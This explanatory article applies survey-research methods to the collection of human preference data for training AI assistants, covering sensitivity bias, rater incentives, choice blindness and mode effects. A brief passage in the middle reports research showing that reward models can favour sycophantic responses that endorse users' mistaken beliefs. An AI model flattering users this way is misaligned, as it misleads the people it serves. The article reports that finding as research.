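# Survey methods for sensitive opinions in the collection of AI preference data

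## How preference data is collected and what makes a question sensitive

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on people's judgements. A person, called a rater, reads a prompt and two or more responses from a language model, and records which response is better. These records are called preference data. Developers rely on them because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a separate model, the reward model, to predict which response people will judge better. They then adjust the assistant so that the reward model gives its responses high scores.

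Most preference judgements, such as choosing the clearer of two recipes, carry no risk for the rater. But some prompts concern immigration, abortion, religion or race, and on these a rater may record a judgement that differs from their private one. Survey researchers have dealt with this problem for decades.

### From one judgement to a changed assistant

Suppose the prompt is "Should the government lower the limit on immigration?" Response A lays out the arguments on both sides without reaching a conclusion. Response B lays out the same arguments and concludes that a lower limit would be reasonable. A rater reads both and picks one.

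Raters are often paid workers hired through a data vendor. In the usual arrangement, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the AI company signs a contract with the vendor, the two agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor's workers deliver comparisons in weekly batches. A small contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks. In an early interface at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude assistant, raters talked with the model and used an eight-point scale, with no midpoint for ties, to mark how strongly they preferred one response to the other. Before training the reward model, Anthropic's researchers kept only which response the rater preferred, not how strongly. Consumer products collect similar data from users, who compare two answers side by side or press a thumbs-up button.

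According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), the resulting datasets typically contain the prompt, the candidate responses, and a label for the preferred one, often with a timestamp and only sometimes with an identifier for the rater. These records do not include the rater's reason for the choice.

The next step turns many such labels into scores. Developers commonly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

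$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater from the pool picks A over B for this prompt. r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two responses, which can be any real number. The sigmoid converts the difference between the scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. If A scores one point higher than B, the probability is about 0.73, and if A scores one point lower, it is about 0.27. Adding ten to every score doesn't change the probability, because only the difference matters.

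Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If 70% of raters choose A, a perfect fit gives a score difference of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The formula assigns each response a single score for all raters, so it represents disagreement among them only as chance.

Finally, the developers train the assistant to produce responses that score highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses an idealized result of this step, in which training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(β·r), where r is the response's score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A larger β means that the developers push harder toward high scores and away from the original model. If A scores 0.85 higher than B, the odds of A against B grow by a factor of 2.3 when β is 1, and by almost 13 when β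 is 3.

The effect can extend beyond this pair. A reward model predicts preferences from features of the text, so it may learn to score non-committal answers higher on political prompts that no rater saw.

### What makes a judgement sensitive

A question is sensitive when the person answering expects embarrassment, disapproval, lost work, or some other harm if others learn the answer. A person's stated view is the answer they give to a direct question. Their private view is the answer they would give if nobody could learn it or penalise them for it. In a group, the share who report a view when asked directly may differ from the share who hold it. Sensitivity bias is the part of that difference caused by the question's sensitivity. Social desirability bias is the part of sensitivity bias that comes from wanting to look good, to others or to oneself. A rater who changes an answer for fear of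 losing the contract adds to sensitivity bias, but not necessarily to social desirability bias.

The concern that people hide or misstate their opinions under social pressure predates AI preference data. The economist and political scientist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" in 1987 for misrepresenting one's preference under perceived public pressure, and argued that it can make widely disliked policies look popular. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a "spiral of silence", in which people who think their opinion is unpopular keep quiet, which makes the opinion seem rarer than it is and leads more people who share it to keep quiet too.

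A rater's private view is a judgement about two responses, which is not quite the same as an opinion about immigration. Someone who opposes a lower limit on immigration may still think response B is better because it answers the question. But a supervisor could read the recorded choice of B as support for its conclusion. The topic can therefore discourage raters on either side of the issue from reporting which response they think is better.

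In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of a series of value-laden prompts. The researchers compared these rankings with those of a model instructed to apply the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its assistants should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. The differences were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Although these differences are evidence of disagreement with OpenAI's rules, and participants may have meant every ranking they gave, they help identify the prompts on which a ranking reveals something about the person who made it.

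*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons behind the rankings. Participants rated possible features of a response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). One prompt came from a fictional manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership and wants to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On average, participants wanted a clear moral objection but also a neutral tone that did not scold, and they opposed complying with the request within the law "even when the user's motive is to avoid hiring women". A participant who privately favoured complying would have had to enter a positive number beside those words. The ratings alone cannot show whether any participant did favour it. *CoVal* also lists neutrality versus guidance among the trade-offs that people weigh in such cases, which is roughly the choice between A and B in the immigration example.

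A rater may have no private view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of research into people who answer survey questions without holding any opinion on them. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of conversations with language models, they found 44 cases in which one person had given an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 of these as answers with no underlying preference. One rater had scored a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Greater privacy would not have produced better answers from these people, because they were not hiding anything.

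### Why a shared lean survives averaging

Developers expect individual labels to contain mistakes and rely on having many labels to average them out. This doesn't work if the mistakes tend to go in the same direction.

If 1,000 raters judge the immigration pair, 450 might privately think A is better and 550 might think B is better. If one in ten raters in each group presses the wrong button by mistake, A loses 45 votes and gains 55. The mistakes nearly cancel, and A's net gain of 10 votes moves the result slightly toward a tie. B keeps its expected lead as long as fewer than half of the raters in each group make this mistake.

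Suppose instead that no rater makes a mistake, but one in five of those who prefer B report A because they don't want to be on record as favouring a case for lower limits. Everyone who prefers A reports A, so A gains 110 votes.

| What the raters do | Recorded choices for A | Fitted r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports their private view | 450 of 1,000 | −0.20 |
| One in ten presses the wrong button | 460 of 1,000 | −0.16 |
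| One in five of those who prefer B report A | 560 of 1,000 | +0.24 |

The shared lean has reversed the order of the scores. Hiring more raters does not correct this. With 100,000 raters, the margin of sampling error falls from about three percentage points to about 0.3, but the estimate is still centered on the wrong figure, and the reward model fits that figure as if it were the preference. The score difference is 0.44 higher than it would be with honest answers. In the idealized optimization above, this multiplies the odds of A against B by about 1.6 when β is 1 and by about nine when β is 5.

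Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do similar arithmetic for bias caused by the strain of working with distressing material. In their example, one label in five comes from a strained rater, and strain raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of response by 15 percentage points. The overall share of raters' choices going to that kind of response then rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and the score difference shifts by about 0.12. They call these figures illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Their model treats this average shift separately from correlation between raters. Raters who share a vendor and working conditions tend to answer alike, which reduces the amount of independent information. With a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average shift, so the data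 can be biased even when every rater decides independently, if enough of them lean the same way.

Haphazard errors can shift results in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues compared raters who scored similar prompts consistently with raters who did not. The consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher. Dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The cause is unclear. Haphazard answers may explain part of the gap, because on a scale with fixed ends they pull a high average toward the middle, much as wrong button presses pull a vote toward a tie. Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as the cause because inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks.

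The effect of a biased reward model on an assistant is better established. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt containing such a belief, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model produce several responses to each prompt and kept only the highest-scoring one. As the number of responses per prompt grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher on average and less common on the others.

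The same work includes a precise condition for when raters' choices produce such a tilt. It converts the share of raters who prefer the agreeing response to the correcting one into log-odds for each pair, then averages over all such pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula can represent the raters' choices exactly, the scores favour agreement on average when this number is positive. The number can be negative even if most raters prefer the agreeing response in most pairs, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement. Raters may sincerely like responses that side with the user, and the reward model would be the same as if their preferences were insincere.

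### Survey methodology and three separate aims

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) made an early call to bring survey expertise into this work in *Position*, a paper for machine-learning researchers. They point out that a rater's screen looks much like a web survey, and that questions such as which response is more helpful ask for opinions. They also acknowledge that surveys mostly ask people about themselves and aim to estimate a share of the population, whereas developers want labels from which a model can predict new cases.

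The paper's argument rests on a standard account of how people answer questions, in which they understand the question, search memory, form a judgement, and fit it to the options on offer. Errors can occur at each step, and at the last one people may change a true answer to avoid revealing something sensitive. The paper recommends that developers first test instructions on a small group, randomize the order of items, record how long raters spend on each screen, and include items with known answers. It also recommends that they recruit a wider range of raters or weight the labels to match the population, and publish how they collected the data. One experiment that the paper cites supports the general idea: raters flagged more hate speech and offensive language when the two questions appeared on separate screens, and models trained on those labels performed better. Most of these remedies, though,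 deal with carelessness, unclear wording and unrepresentative raters, so a rater who understands the question but conceals the answer would pass nearly all of the checks.

Survey researchers have more specialized tools for dealing with concealment, and what these tools can do for a developer depends on the aim. One aim is to detect a gap between a group's reported and private preferences. In the immigration example, this would mean learning that 56% of raters chose A while only 45% privately preferred it. A list experiment, in which respondents report only how many items on a list they agree with, gives this kind of estimate. It does not identify the 110 raters who misreported or change any of the 1,000 labels.

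A developer may instead want to reduce the gap between what raters think and what they record during collection. Self-administered questionnaires aim to do this by removing the interviewer. Conjoint experiments vary several features of the options at once, so that no single choice clearly reveals a rater's view on the sensitive feature. These methods may produce better labels, but a developer needs a separate measurement to know how much better.

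The remaining aim is to correct the trained model while accepting that some labels are wrong, which requires a known error rate. Suppose 56% of raters report preferring A, but one in five of those who privately prefer B report A. If p is the share who privately prefer A, then p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.56, so p = 0.45. In randomized response, a chance device with known odds decides whether an answer reflects the respondent's view, so the rate of errors added by the device is known. Ordinary preference data includes no such error rate. A recorded share of 56% is equally consistent with a pool in which a fifth of B's supporters conceal their view and one in which 56% sincerely prefer A. Asking the same raters again would not separate the two cases, because someone who conceals a view once can conceal it again.

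## Why a rater may report a view they do not hold

In the immigration example, a rater who privately prefers response B would report A only if they expected something bad to follow from reporting B. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, break that expectation into parts. They argue that a person's answer suffers from sensitivity bias if and only if four conditions hold together:

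1. The person has a social referent in mind, meaning someone who might learn and judge the answer. This can be another person, an organisation, or the person themselves.
2. The person believes that the referent can work out the answer, exactly or approximately.
3. The person believes that the referent prefers a particular answer, or prefers no answer at all.
4. The person expects a cost, to themselves or to others, if they do not give the preferred answer. The cost may be embarrassment, lost money, prison or violence.

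All four conditions concern what the respondent believes. Respondents' trust in a promise of confidentiality can therefore affect how honestly they answer, whether or not the survey keeps that promise.

If any condition is missing, a direct question may work well. Blair and colleagues cite a study of vote buying in the Philippines, where direct questions seemed to produce little bias even though the practice is illegal. Its author suggested that vote buying might be too common to hide, or that the authorities rarely enforce the law. In either case, respondents would have known that vote buying was illegal but expected little harm from admitting to it.

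### Applying the conditions to a paid rater

Someone taking a survey at home may answer with the interviewer, a spouse in the next room, or the government in mind. A paid rater is more likely to think of the reviewer who checks the work, the platform that lists it, or the AI company that buys it. Raters may also differ in who they think they are working for, and one who deals only with a vendor may have to guess who the client is. Blair and colleagues show that respondents to the Afrobarometer, a series of opinion surveys in African countries, varied widely in who they thought had sponsored it.

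Paid raters have good reason to believe that someone can see their individual choices. They work under an account to get paid, and a vendor can't check the quality of their work without looking at some of it. The final dataset may omit their identity, but they can't confirm this while working. By contrast, a user who presses a thumbs-up button in a consumer product may assume that nobody will look at that click.

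Raters can often infer from the client's instructions which answer the client prefers. A balanced answer looks like the safe choice if the instructions ask for balance on political topics, as does a direct answer if they ask for directness. If the instructions don't indicate a preference, raters may go by the client's reputation or by what they think other raters will choose. When the vendor scores raters on how often they agree with each other, the safest answer is the one they expect most others to give, which can exaggerate a small majority.

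Raters may misreport their views for reasons unrelated to politics. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, hired raters through Prolific, a marketplace for paid research participants, and accepted only people with an approval rate of at least 95%. A rater with 100 completed jobs would be eligible with five rejections but not with six. A rater who thinks an unusual choice might look like careless work therefore has a financial reason to avoid it, even if no reviewer has ever rejected work over a political judgement.

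| Possible referent | What it may be able to see | Answer the rater may think it prefers | Expected cost of another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer at the vendor | Individual choices under the rater's account | The one that fits the instructions or the majority | Rejected work, loss of the contract |
| Platform | Mainly whether clients approved the work | None on the topic itself | A lower rating and fewer jobs |
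| AI company (the client) | The labels, sometimes with an identifier | The one that fits its published rules or reputation | Removal from the project |
| The rater's own self-image | Everything | The one that a fair or loyal person would choose | Guilt or discomfort |

Raters' answers should be biased toward what they think their referent prefers, so raters with different referents can lean in opposite directions. Blair and colleagues note that people hide racist views in some circles and flaunt them in others. One rater might avoid response B because a reviewer could read that choice as hostility to immigrants, while another might avoid response A because it seems evasive and the instructions ask for useful answers.

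The two leans partly cancel in the total. If π* is the share who privately prefer A and π is the share who report it, the sensitivity bias is

$$\pi - \pi^* = (1-\pi^*)\,f_B - \pi^*\,f_A$$

where f_B is the fraction of B's private supporters who report A, and f_A is the fraction of A's private supporters who report B. In the earlier example, where a fifth of B's supporters and none of A's concealed their view, the bias was 0.55 × 0.2, or 11 percentage points. If a fifth of A's supporters also concealed their view, the bias would fall to two points. If just over 24% of them did, it would vanish, although 220 of the 1,000 labels would still be false. A developer who found no gap for the whole pool could not conclude that raters had answered honestly. The false labels would matter as soon as the developer trained separate reward models for different groups of raters, or hired more raters from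 one group than from the other.

Bias is likely to be largest where a reviewer checks identifiable work, the preferred answer is obvious, most raters agree on what it is, and they need the job. It should be small where raters think nobody is looking or can't tell which answer anyone wants. Even in the first setting, a bias of 11 points would be high compared with ordinary surveys, since Blair and colleagues found biases typically below 10 points across three decades of list experiments.

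Blair and colleagues assume that respondents understand that the question asks for their own true answer. A rater may instead read "Which response is better?" as "Which response does the company want?" This rater is not concealing anything, because they are answering the question they think they were asked. The remedy is a clearer question. Some developers want raters to apply the company's rules, in which case the rater's private view is not relevant.

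### Managing impressions and deceiving oneself

The most familiar explanation for sensitivity bias is self-presentation. The sociologist Erving Goffman argued in 1959 that people have an idea of how others see them and act to improve that impression. A rater who does this knows which response they prefer but reports the other one.

In self-deception, raters misreport their views to protect their own self-image. For example, a rater judging responses to the earlier prompt, from a manager who wants to avoid hiring women without getting sued, might find a compliant answer more useful but think of themselves as someone who would never approve of it. They choose the response that objects, without admitting to themselves that they were drawn to the other. Promising confidentiality doesn't remove this motive, because raters still know their own answers.

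A self-deceiving rater believes the view they report, so they would give the same answer in private. Blair and colleagues would still call the result sensitivity bias, because they compare the answer with the person's true attitude. A method that works by hiding answers from other people might therefore find no gap between public and private answers in a pool full of self-deceiving raters.

Self-deception also differs from lack of effort. A survey respondent who doesn't try hard enough to remember whether they voted may give a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to sensitivity, and so may a rater who skims two long responses. Attitudes that people don't know they hold probably fall outside the theory, since nobody can report them accurately even if they want to.

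### Choosing differently when the choice trains an AI

A rater's answers, unlike a survey respondent's, change a product as well as describe an opinion. This gives raters another reason to choose differently than they ordinarily would. A group at Washington University in St. Louis has studied this effect with a bargaining game.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Someone who cared only about the money at hand would accept any offer above zero, but people commonly turn down low offers.

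In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had participants respond to 24 proposals for splitting $10, with offers from $1 to $6. Half the proposals supposedly came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and on each round showed them a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the AI would learn from the offer. The other 103 played the same game with no mention of training and no webcam.

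Participants who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3. The difference was about 0.36 standard deviations, estimated from the test statistic (t = 2.62) and the group sizes. The groups did not differ on offers of $4 to $6.

Participants in the first experiment might have been acting out of self-interest, since a fairer AI would have made them better offers later. So the researchers ran a second experiment with three groups. A control group of 101 people heard nothing about training, 127 expected to meet the AI they trained, and 107 learned that only others would meet the AI they trained. Both training groups rejected more low offers than the control group did. The implied differences were larger than in the first experiment, about 0.62 standard deviations for those training an AI for themselves and 0.69 for those training one for others. The two training groups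 did not differ detectably, so the hope of better offers does not seem to explain the result.

The rejections cost participants little. The researchers picked one round at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it. Rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was picked, or a little over half a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more money at stake, and that their findings may not extend beyond settings like the game.

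Treiman and colleagues later reported five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024). Participants again changed their behaviour to encourage fair offers, whether or not they could benefit. The researchers then invited them to play again and told them that their choices would not train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected more low offers. The researchers concluded that the behaviour had become a habit. If raters form habits in the same way, a habit from one project could carry over to another with different aims.

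*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested whether people reason their way to this behaviour. Its three experiments reversed the AI's role, so that it would learn to respond to offers made in a later session by the participants themselves or by other participants. Accepting low offers would earn a participant more money immediately and teach the AI to accept low offers from people later. Someone maximising income should therefore have accepted every offer. Participants still rejected unfair offers, and the researchers took this as a sign that participants were relying on intuition.

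That inference is less well supported than the finding. The experiments are evidence against careful selfishness, but a person who thought hard about fairness and decided that an AI should refuse bad deals would also have rejected the offers. The choices alone are not enough to determine whether a person who rejected them acted on impulse or on principle.

In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some participants decide whether to contribute to AI training and whether to read about how it would use their data. Most opted in but did not read the information. They behaved much like participants who knew nothing about any training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. Merely knowing that a choice would train an AI was apparently not enough to change it. This fits poorly with the idea that people react automatically to any mention of AI. But because participants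 chose whether to read the information, those who did may have cared more about fairness from the start.

### A false report or a considered wish

These experiments show that people choose differently when they are training an AI, but not that anyone misreported a view. Participants may have had sincere answers to two different questions, whether they would take $2 out of $10 and whether an AI should learn that it can offer people that split. Someone can consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second.

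A preference rating can reflect either the rater's own taste or their view of what an assistant should do. A rater may enjoy response B, which takes a position on immigration, and still think that an assistant used by millions of people should give response A. If they record A, they have reported the latter. This is more useful to many developers, and for them a method that recovered the rater's personal taste would make the data worse.

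To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary who can see the answers independently of what the answers are for. Applied to the ultimatum game, the explanations make different predictions:

| Reason for rejecting low offers | If nobody can see the answers but they still train the AI | If others can see the answers but they no longer train the AI |
|---|---|---|
| To look fair to an observer | Rejections fall | Rejections continue |
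| To teach the AI to make fair offers | Rejections continue | Rejections fall |
| Out of habit | Rejections continue | Rejections continue |

The 2023 experiments could not separate a wish to teach the AI from concern about what the researchers would think. The webcam picture reminded participants of the training, but it may also have made them feel watched, and the control group saw no such picture. The 2024 finding that the behaviour continued after participants could no longer teach the AI suggests that a wish to teach does not fully explain it. This finding is compatible with a wish to teach that became a habit, and also with concern about the researchers' opinion.

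WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports that the researchers did not ask participants about their motives. In it, Kool suggested that people may have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers without thinking about the consequences. Asking would have helped, though people who want to look fair may also give flattering accounts of their motives.

A developer collecting preference data could ask raters both which response they like better and which one the assistant should give to everyone. If a rater's ordinary choices match their answer to the second question, and still do when nobody can trace the answers, a considered wish is the better explanation. If the choices change once the answers are untraceable, it becomes more likely that the rater was concealing a view. Self-deception would still be hard to rule out, because someone may reject an offer in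 order to feel like a good teacher, and anonymity doesn't remove that motive.

### When there is no private view to hide

The argument so far depends on the assumption that each rater has a private view. Blair and colleagues explicitly make the same assumption, that every respondent has exactly one true answer, which may differ from the one they give. They acknowledge that this fails when people have no attitude on a subject, even if they would answer a question about it. Sensitivity bias then has no meaning, because there is no true answer to compare with the one given.

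Raters may often report views they do not hold. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when researchers asked people the same policy questions months apart, many gave almost unrelated answers. He called such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later psychologists described constructed preferences, which people form when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. These preferences are real at that moment but can change with the wording or the setting. For example, a treatment with a "90% survival rate" attracts more support than one with a "10% mortality rate", although the two descriptions are equivalent.

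Ghafouri and colleagues use these ideas to sort raters' responses into four categories:

- **Non-attitudes** come from raters who have no preference and answer because the task requires it. The researchers recommend excluding these responses or giving them less weight.
- **Constructed preferences** depend on which features of a response happen to stand out. The recommended remedy is to ask the question more carefully.
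- **Measurement artifacts** come from a failure in the task, such as a misread scale or a response that the rater did not read. This category also covers raters who understand a criterion differently, as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.
- **Genuine preferences** reflect the rater's values or tastes, though these may not yet be firm. Only these are suitable as training data without correction.

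The researchers applied the categories to the 44 inconsistent PRISM cases described earlier and found 25 non-attitudes (57%), 14 constructed preferences (32%), four measurement artifacts and one genuine but unsettled preference.

One constructed preference concerned whether Kanye West is a good role model. The model declined to take a position, and the same rater scored its reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers suggest that the reply looked balanced the first time and evasive the second. Response A in the immigration example could also be read either way. In the only case of a genuine preference, a model had agreed that anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person, and the rater scored its reply 63 and 85.

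The 57% is a share of large inconsistencies, not of ratings in general, because the researchers selected cases in which scores had moved by at least 15 points. Before they narrowed the sample to identical exchanges, about a fifth of the closely similar pairs in PRISM showed a gap of that size. Genuine preferences were bound to be rare among the 44 cases, because the main sign of a genuine preference is stability. The sample is also small. Even if all 44 cases were independent, the sampling uncertainty for non-attitudes would range from roughly 42% to 70%. They may not be independent, since one rater's three scores for a greeting could supply up to three pairs.

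The classification also required judgement. The researchers counted a case as a non-attitude when the content offered no plausible basis for a preference. They reported that all the inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes, while most of those on value-laden content were constructed preferences. This pattern follows partly from the definitions, but it suggests that unstable ratings on political and moral prompts come more often from competing considerations than from having no reaction.

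The PluriHarms dataset provides a separate check on how much wording affects ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in it that they considered equivalent in meaning, and compared the harm scores each rater gave to the two prompts in a pair. The scores differed by less than 15 points on a 100-point scale in 71% of the 281 comparisons, and by more than 30 points in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request phrased differently.

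Raters sometimes construct a preference only when asked for one, which makes hidden views harder to detect. Suppose a rater has no settled opinion about A and B, and the instructions mention that the client values neutrality. With neutrality in mind, the rater sincerely concludes that A is better. On an anonymous form without those instructions, the same rater might sincerely choose B. Both answers are honest, but they differ as they would if the rater had concealed a view. A gap between public and private answers therefore does not prove misreporting, particularly if the settings differ in anything besides privacy.

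Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checks such as repeating items and varying the wording, but a rater who always conceals the same view would pass them and be counted as having a genuine preference. The researchers acknowledge a similar problem with raters who consistently apply an unusual reading of "helpful".

### Defending a choice that the rater did not make

Researchers can also test how firmly people hold a judgement by presenting a different one as theirs and seeing whether they object. In the original choice-blindness experiments, published in 2005, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers then secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made.

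Wu adapted this to AI preference data. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses to everyday prompts, drawn from a dataset published by Anthropic. After half of the comparisons, Wu showed the participant a single response on a new page, said that the participant had selected it, and asked why. On four of these pages, Wu showed the response that the participant had rejected.

Participants pointed out the substitution in 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never did. One participant had chosen an answer explaining why people link Lucifer with the planet Venus. When the page instead displayed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

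Not all of the remaining 91% were fooled. In 42 cases the explanation drew on the substituted response, as in the Lucifer example. In 69 it described features of the response the participant had originally chosen, which suggests that some memory of the choice remained. The other 71 explanations were too vague to trace to either response. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had not objected to any swap during the task described the swap.

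Their silence could be a case of sensitivity bias. A paid participant who suspects an error on the page may think the researcher wants a plausible explanation and could reject work that questions the task. All four conditions would then hold, and the participant would explain a choice they knew they had not made. Wu argues that it makes no practical difference whether participants secretly noticed, because a platform records only labels. But nobody swaps the responses in ordinary preference collection, so the platform records the original choice. The 91% figure is evidence of how weakly people hold such judgements, or how reluctant they are to object, and does not estimate the share of wrong labels.

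Other features of the experiment limit how far it applies to sensitive topics. The page showed only one response, so participants could not compare it with the other, whereas many professional interfaces show both. The prompts were also on general topics, on which few people have prior commitments. Wu cites earlier choice-blindness studies of moral and political attitudes in which participants detected between a third and a half of the reversals. Raters may therefore have firmer views about a pair of responses on immigration than about a pair on the morning star, and more of them would have a view to conceal.

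## Who asks, and who can see the answer

A rater with a firm view about two responses on immigration may still hesitate to report it, depending on who is asking and who will see the answer. Survey researchers study this by asking similar groups the same questions in different ways. If the answers differ because of how the questions were asked, researchers call the difference a mode effect.

In a face-to-face interview, the respondent speaks to a stranger, sometimes where family can hear. In a telephone interview, the stranger can hear the respondent but can't see them. In audio computer-assisted self-interviewing, the respondent listens to recorded questions through headphones and answers on a private screen, usually while an interviewer waits nearby to help. A web survey, which resembles the on-screen task that raters do, has no interviewer.

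### Taking the interviewer away

*Sensitive questions in surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007) reviewed research on how accurately people report drug use, abortion and sexual behaviour. It concluded that misreporting is common and depends largely on the situation. People with something embarrassing to report edit their answers to save face in front of an interviewer, or to avoid trouble from someone else who might find out. Across seven of the studies in that review, people reported illicit drug use a median of 1.3 times as often when they filled in the answers themselves as when an interviewer asked, according to *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014). At that ratio, if 10% of a group would admit drug use to an interviewer, about 13% would report it on a form.

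Higher reporting of sensitive information isn't necessarily more accurate. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) checked accuracy by comparing recent graduates' survey answers with their university's records. They randomly assigned each graduate to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web form, and asked about both flattering and embarrassing parts of the graduate's academic history. Graduates on the web reported more sensitive information than those who spoke to an interviewer, and reported it more accurately. The automated telephone system fell in between. Using the records, the researchers could also separate false answers from differences in who had agreed to take part, which most comparisons of survey modes can't do.

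Whether graduates found a question sensitive depended on their own record as well as on the survey mode. Similarly, a prompt may feel harmless to most raters but risky to the few whose judgement is unpopular, so a developer who asks a typical rater which prompts are sensitive could miss some.

Reported opinions can differ between survey modes too. ICMA's *Social Desirability Bias and Mode Effect*, from an association of local-government managers, describes a Pew Research Center comparison of telephone and web surveys. Telephone respondents were 14 percentage points more likely to say that gays and lesbians face a lot of discrimination, and 18 points more likely to say they were satisfied with their family. There are no records of people's opinions to check these answers against, so the comparison can't establish which were closer to the truth. The differences are consistent with telephone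 respondents wanting to sound tolerant and content to an interviewer.

Even when no interviewer asks the questions, the form of the questionnaire can affect the answers. Turner, Ku and colleagues (1998) randomly assigned 1,690 participants in a national survey of adolescent males to recorded questions on a computer or to a paper questionnaire. Both groups entered their own answers. Estimates of sex between males, injection drug use and sexual contact with people who inject drugs were at least three times as high in the computer group. A threefold rise in a rare behaviour can be a small change in percentage points, for example from 1% to 3%, but an error of that size would be serious for anyone estimating how many people are at risk of HIV.

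Later evidence suggests that such large differences are not typical, and that the recorded voice may not have caused them. Gnambs and Kaspar combined 460 estimates of how reports of behaviours such as drug use differ between computer and paper surveys, from studies with 125,672 participants in total. On average, people reported more undesirable behaviour on computers. The difference was largest for the most sensitive behaviours and for people who answered individually instead of in a group. Adding audio had no detectable benefit.

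Some experiments found the opposite. In *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting*, 368 adolescents in Minnesota answered questions about drugs, sex, crime and abuse on paper or on computers. Those on paper disclosed more, and the computer users who sat closest to other students disclosed least. A screen offers little privacy if a neighbour can read it. Most raters already work at a screen without an interviewer, so developers have little to gain by changing the survey mode, but they can still change who sees the answers.

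### Interviewers, bystanders and machines

An interviewer's identity can suggest which answer will please. Steven Finkel and two colleagues found that before Virginia's 1989 election for governor, white voters were 8 to 11 percentage points more likely to tell a Black interviewer than a white one that they would vote for Douglas Wilder, the Black candidate. Other traits seem to matter less than whether an interviewer asks the questions at all. One experiment on abortion, sexual behaviour and drug use varied whether the interviewer was a nurse, whether the interview took place at home, whether respondents recorded their own answers, which questions came first, and whether the survey used paper or computers. Having respondents record their own answers had the most consistent effect. For a rater, the nearest equivalent to an interviewer is a reviewer or team leader whose name and manner the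 rater knows.

Bystanders can also affect answers. In experiments reviewed by Tourangeau and Yan, adolescents reported less drinking and marijuana use with a parent in the room. Gnambs and Kaspar describe a study in which this happened when adolescents answered on paper but not on a computer, perhaps because the computer seemed more private. The evidence from ordinary interviews is less consistent. In one American survey, a spouse's presence was associated with different answers to five of eight questions about gender roles, but to hardly any of fifteen on marriage, sex and miscellaneous topics. Couples who sit through an interview together may also differ from those who don't. A study that followed families over time found that parents' and children's reports were more similar when a parent was present, but that changes in a parent's presence had no detectable effect on how similar the reports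 were.

It is less obvious how people will respond when the questioner is an AI. *Social Presence in Web Surveys* (Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger, 2001) sets out two conflicting expectations. One theory holds that humanlike features in a computer program lead people to treat it socially, which could bring back the wish to impress. Research on sensitive surveys suggested that computers reduce that wish even when they speak with a human voice. A 2014 experiment with a virtual interviewer, by Gale Lucas and colleagues, helps explain how both could be right. As Gnambs and Kaspar summarize it, people's answers depended on whether they believed a human was watching, regardless of whether one was.

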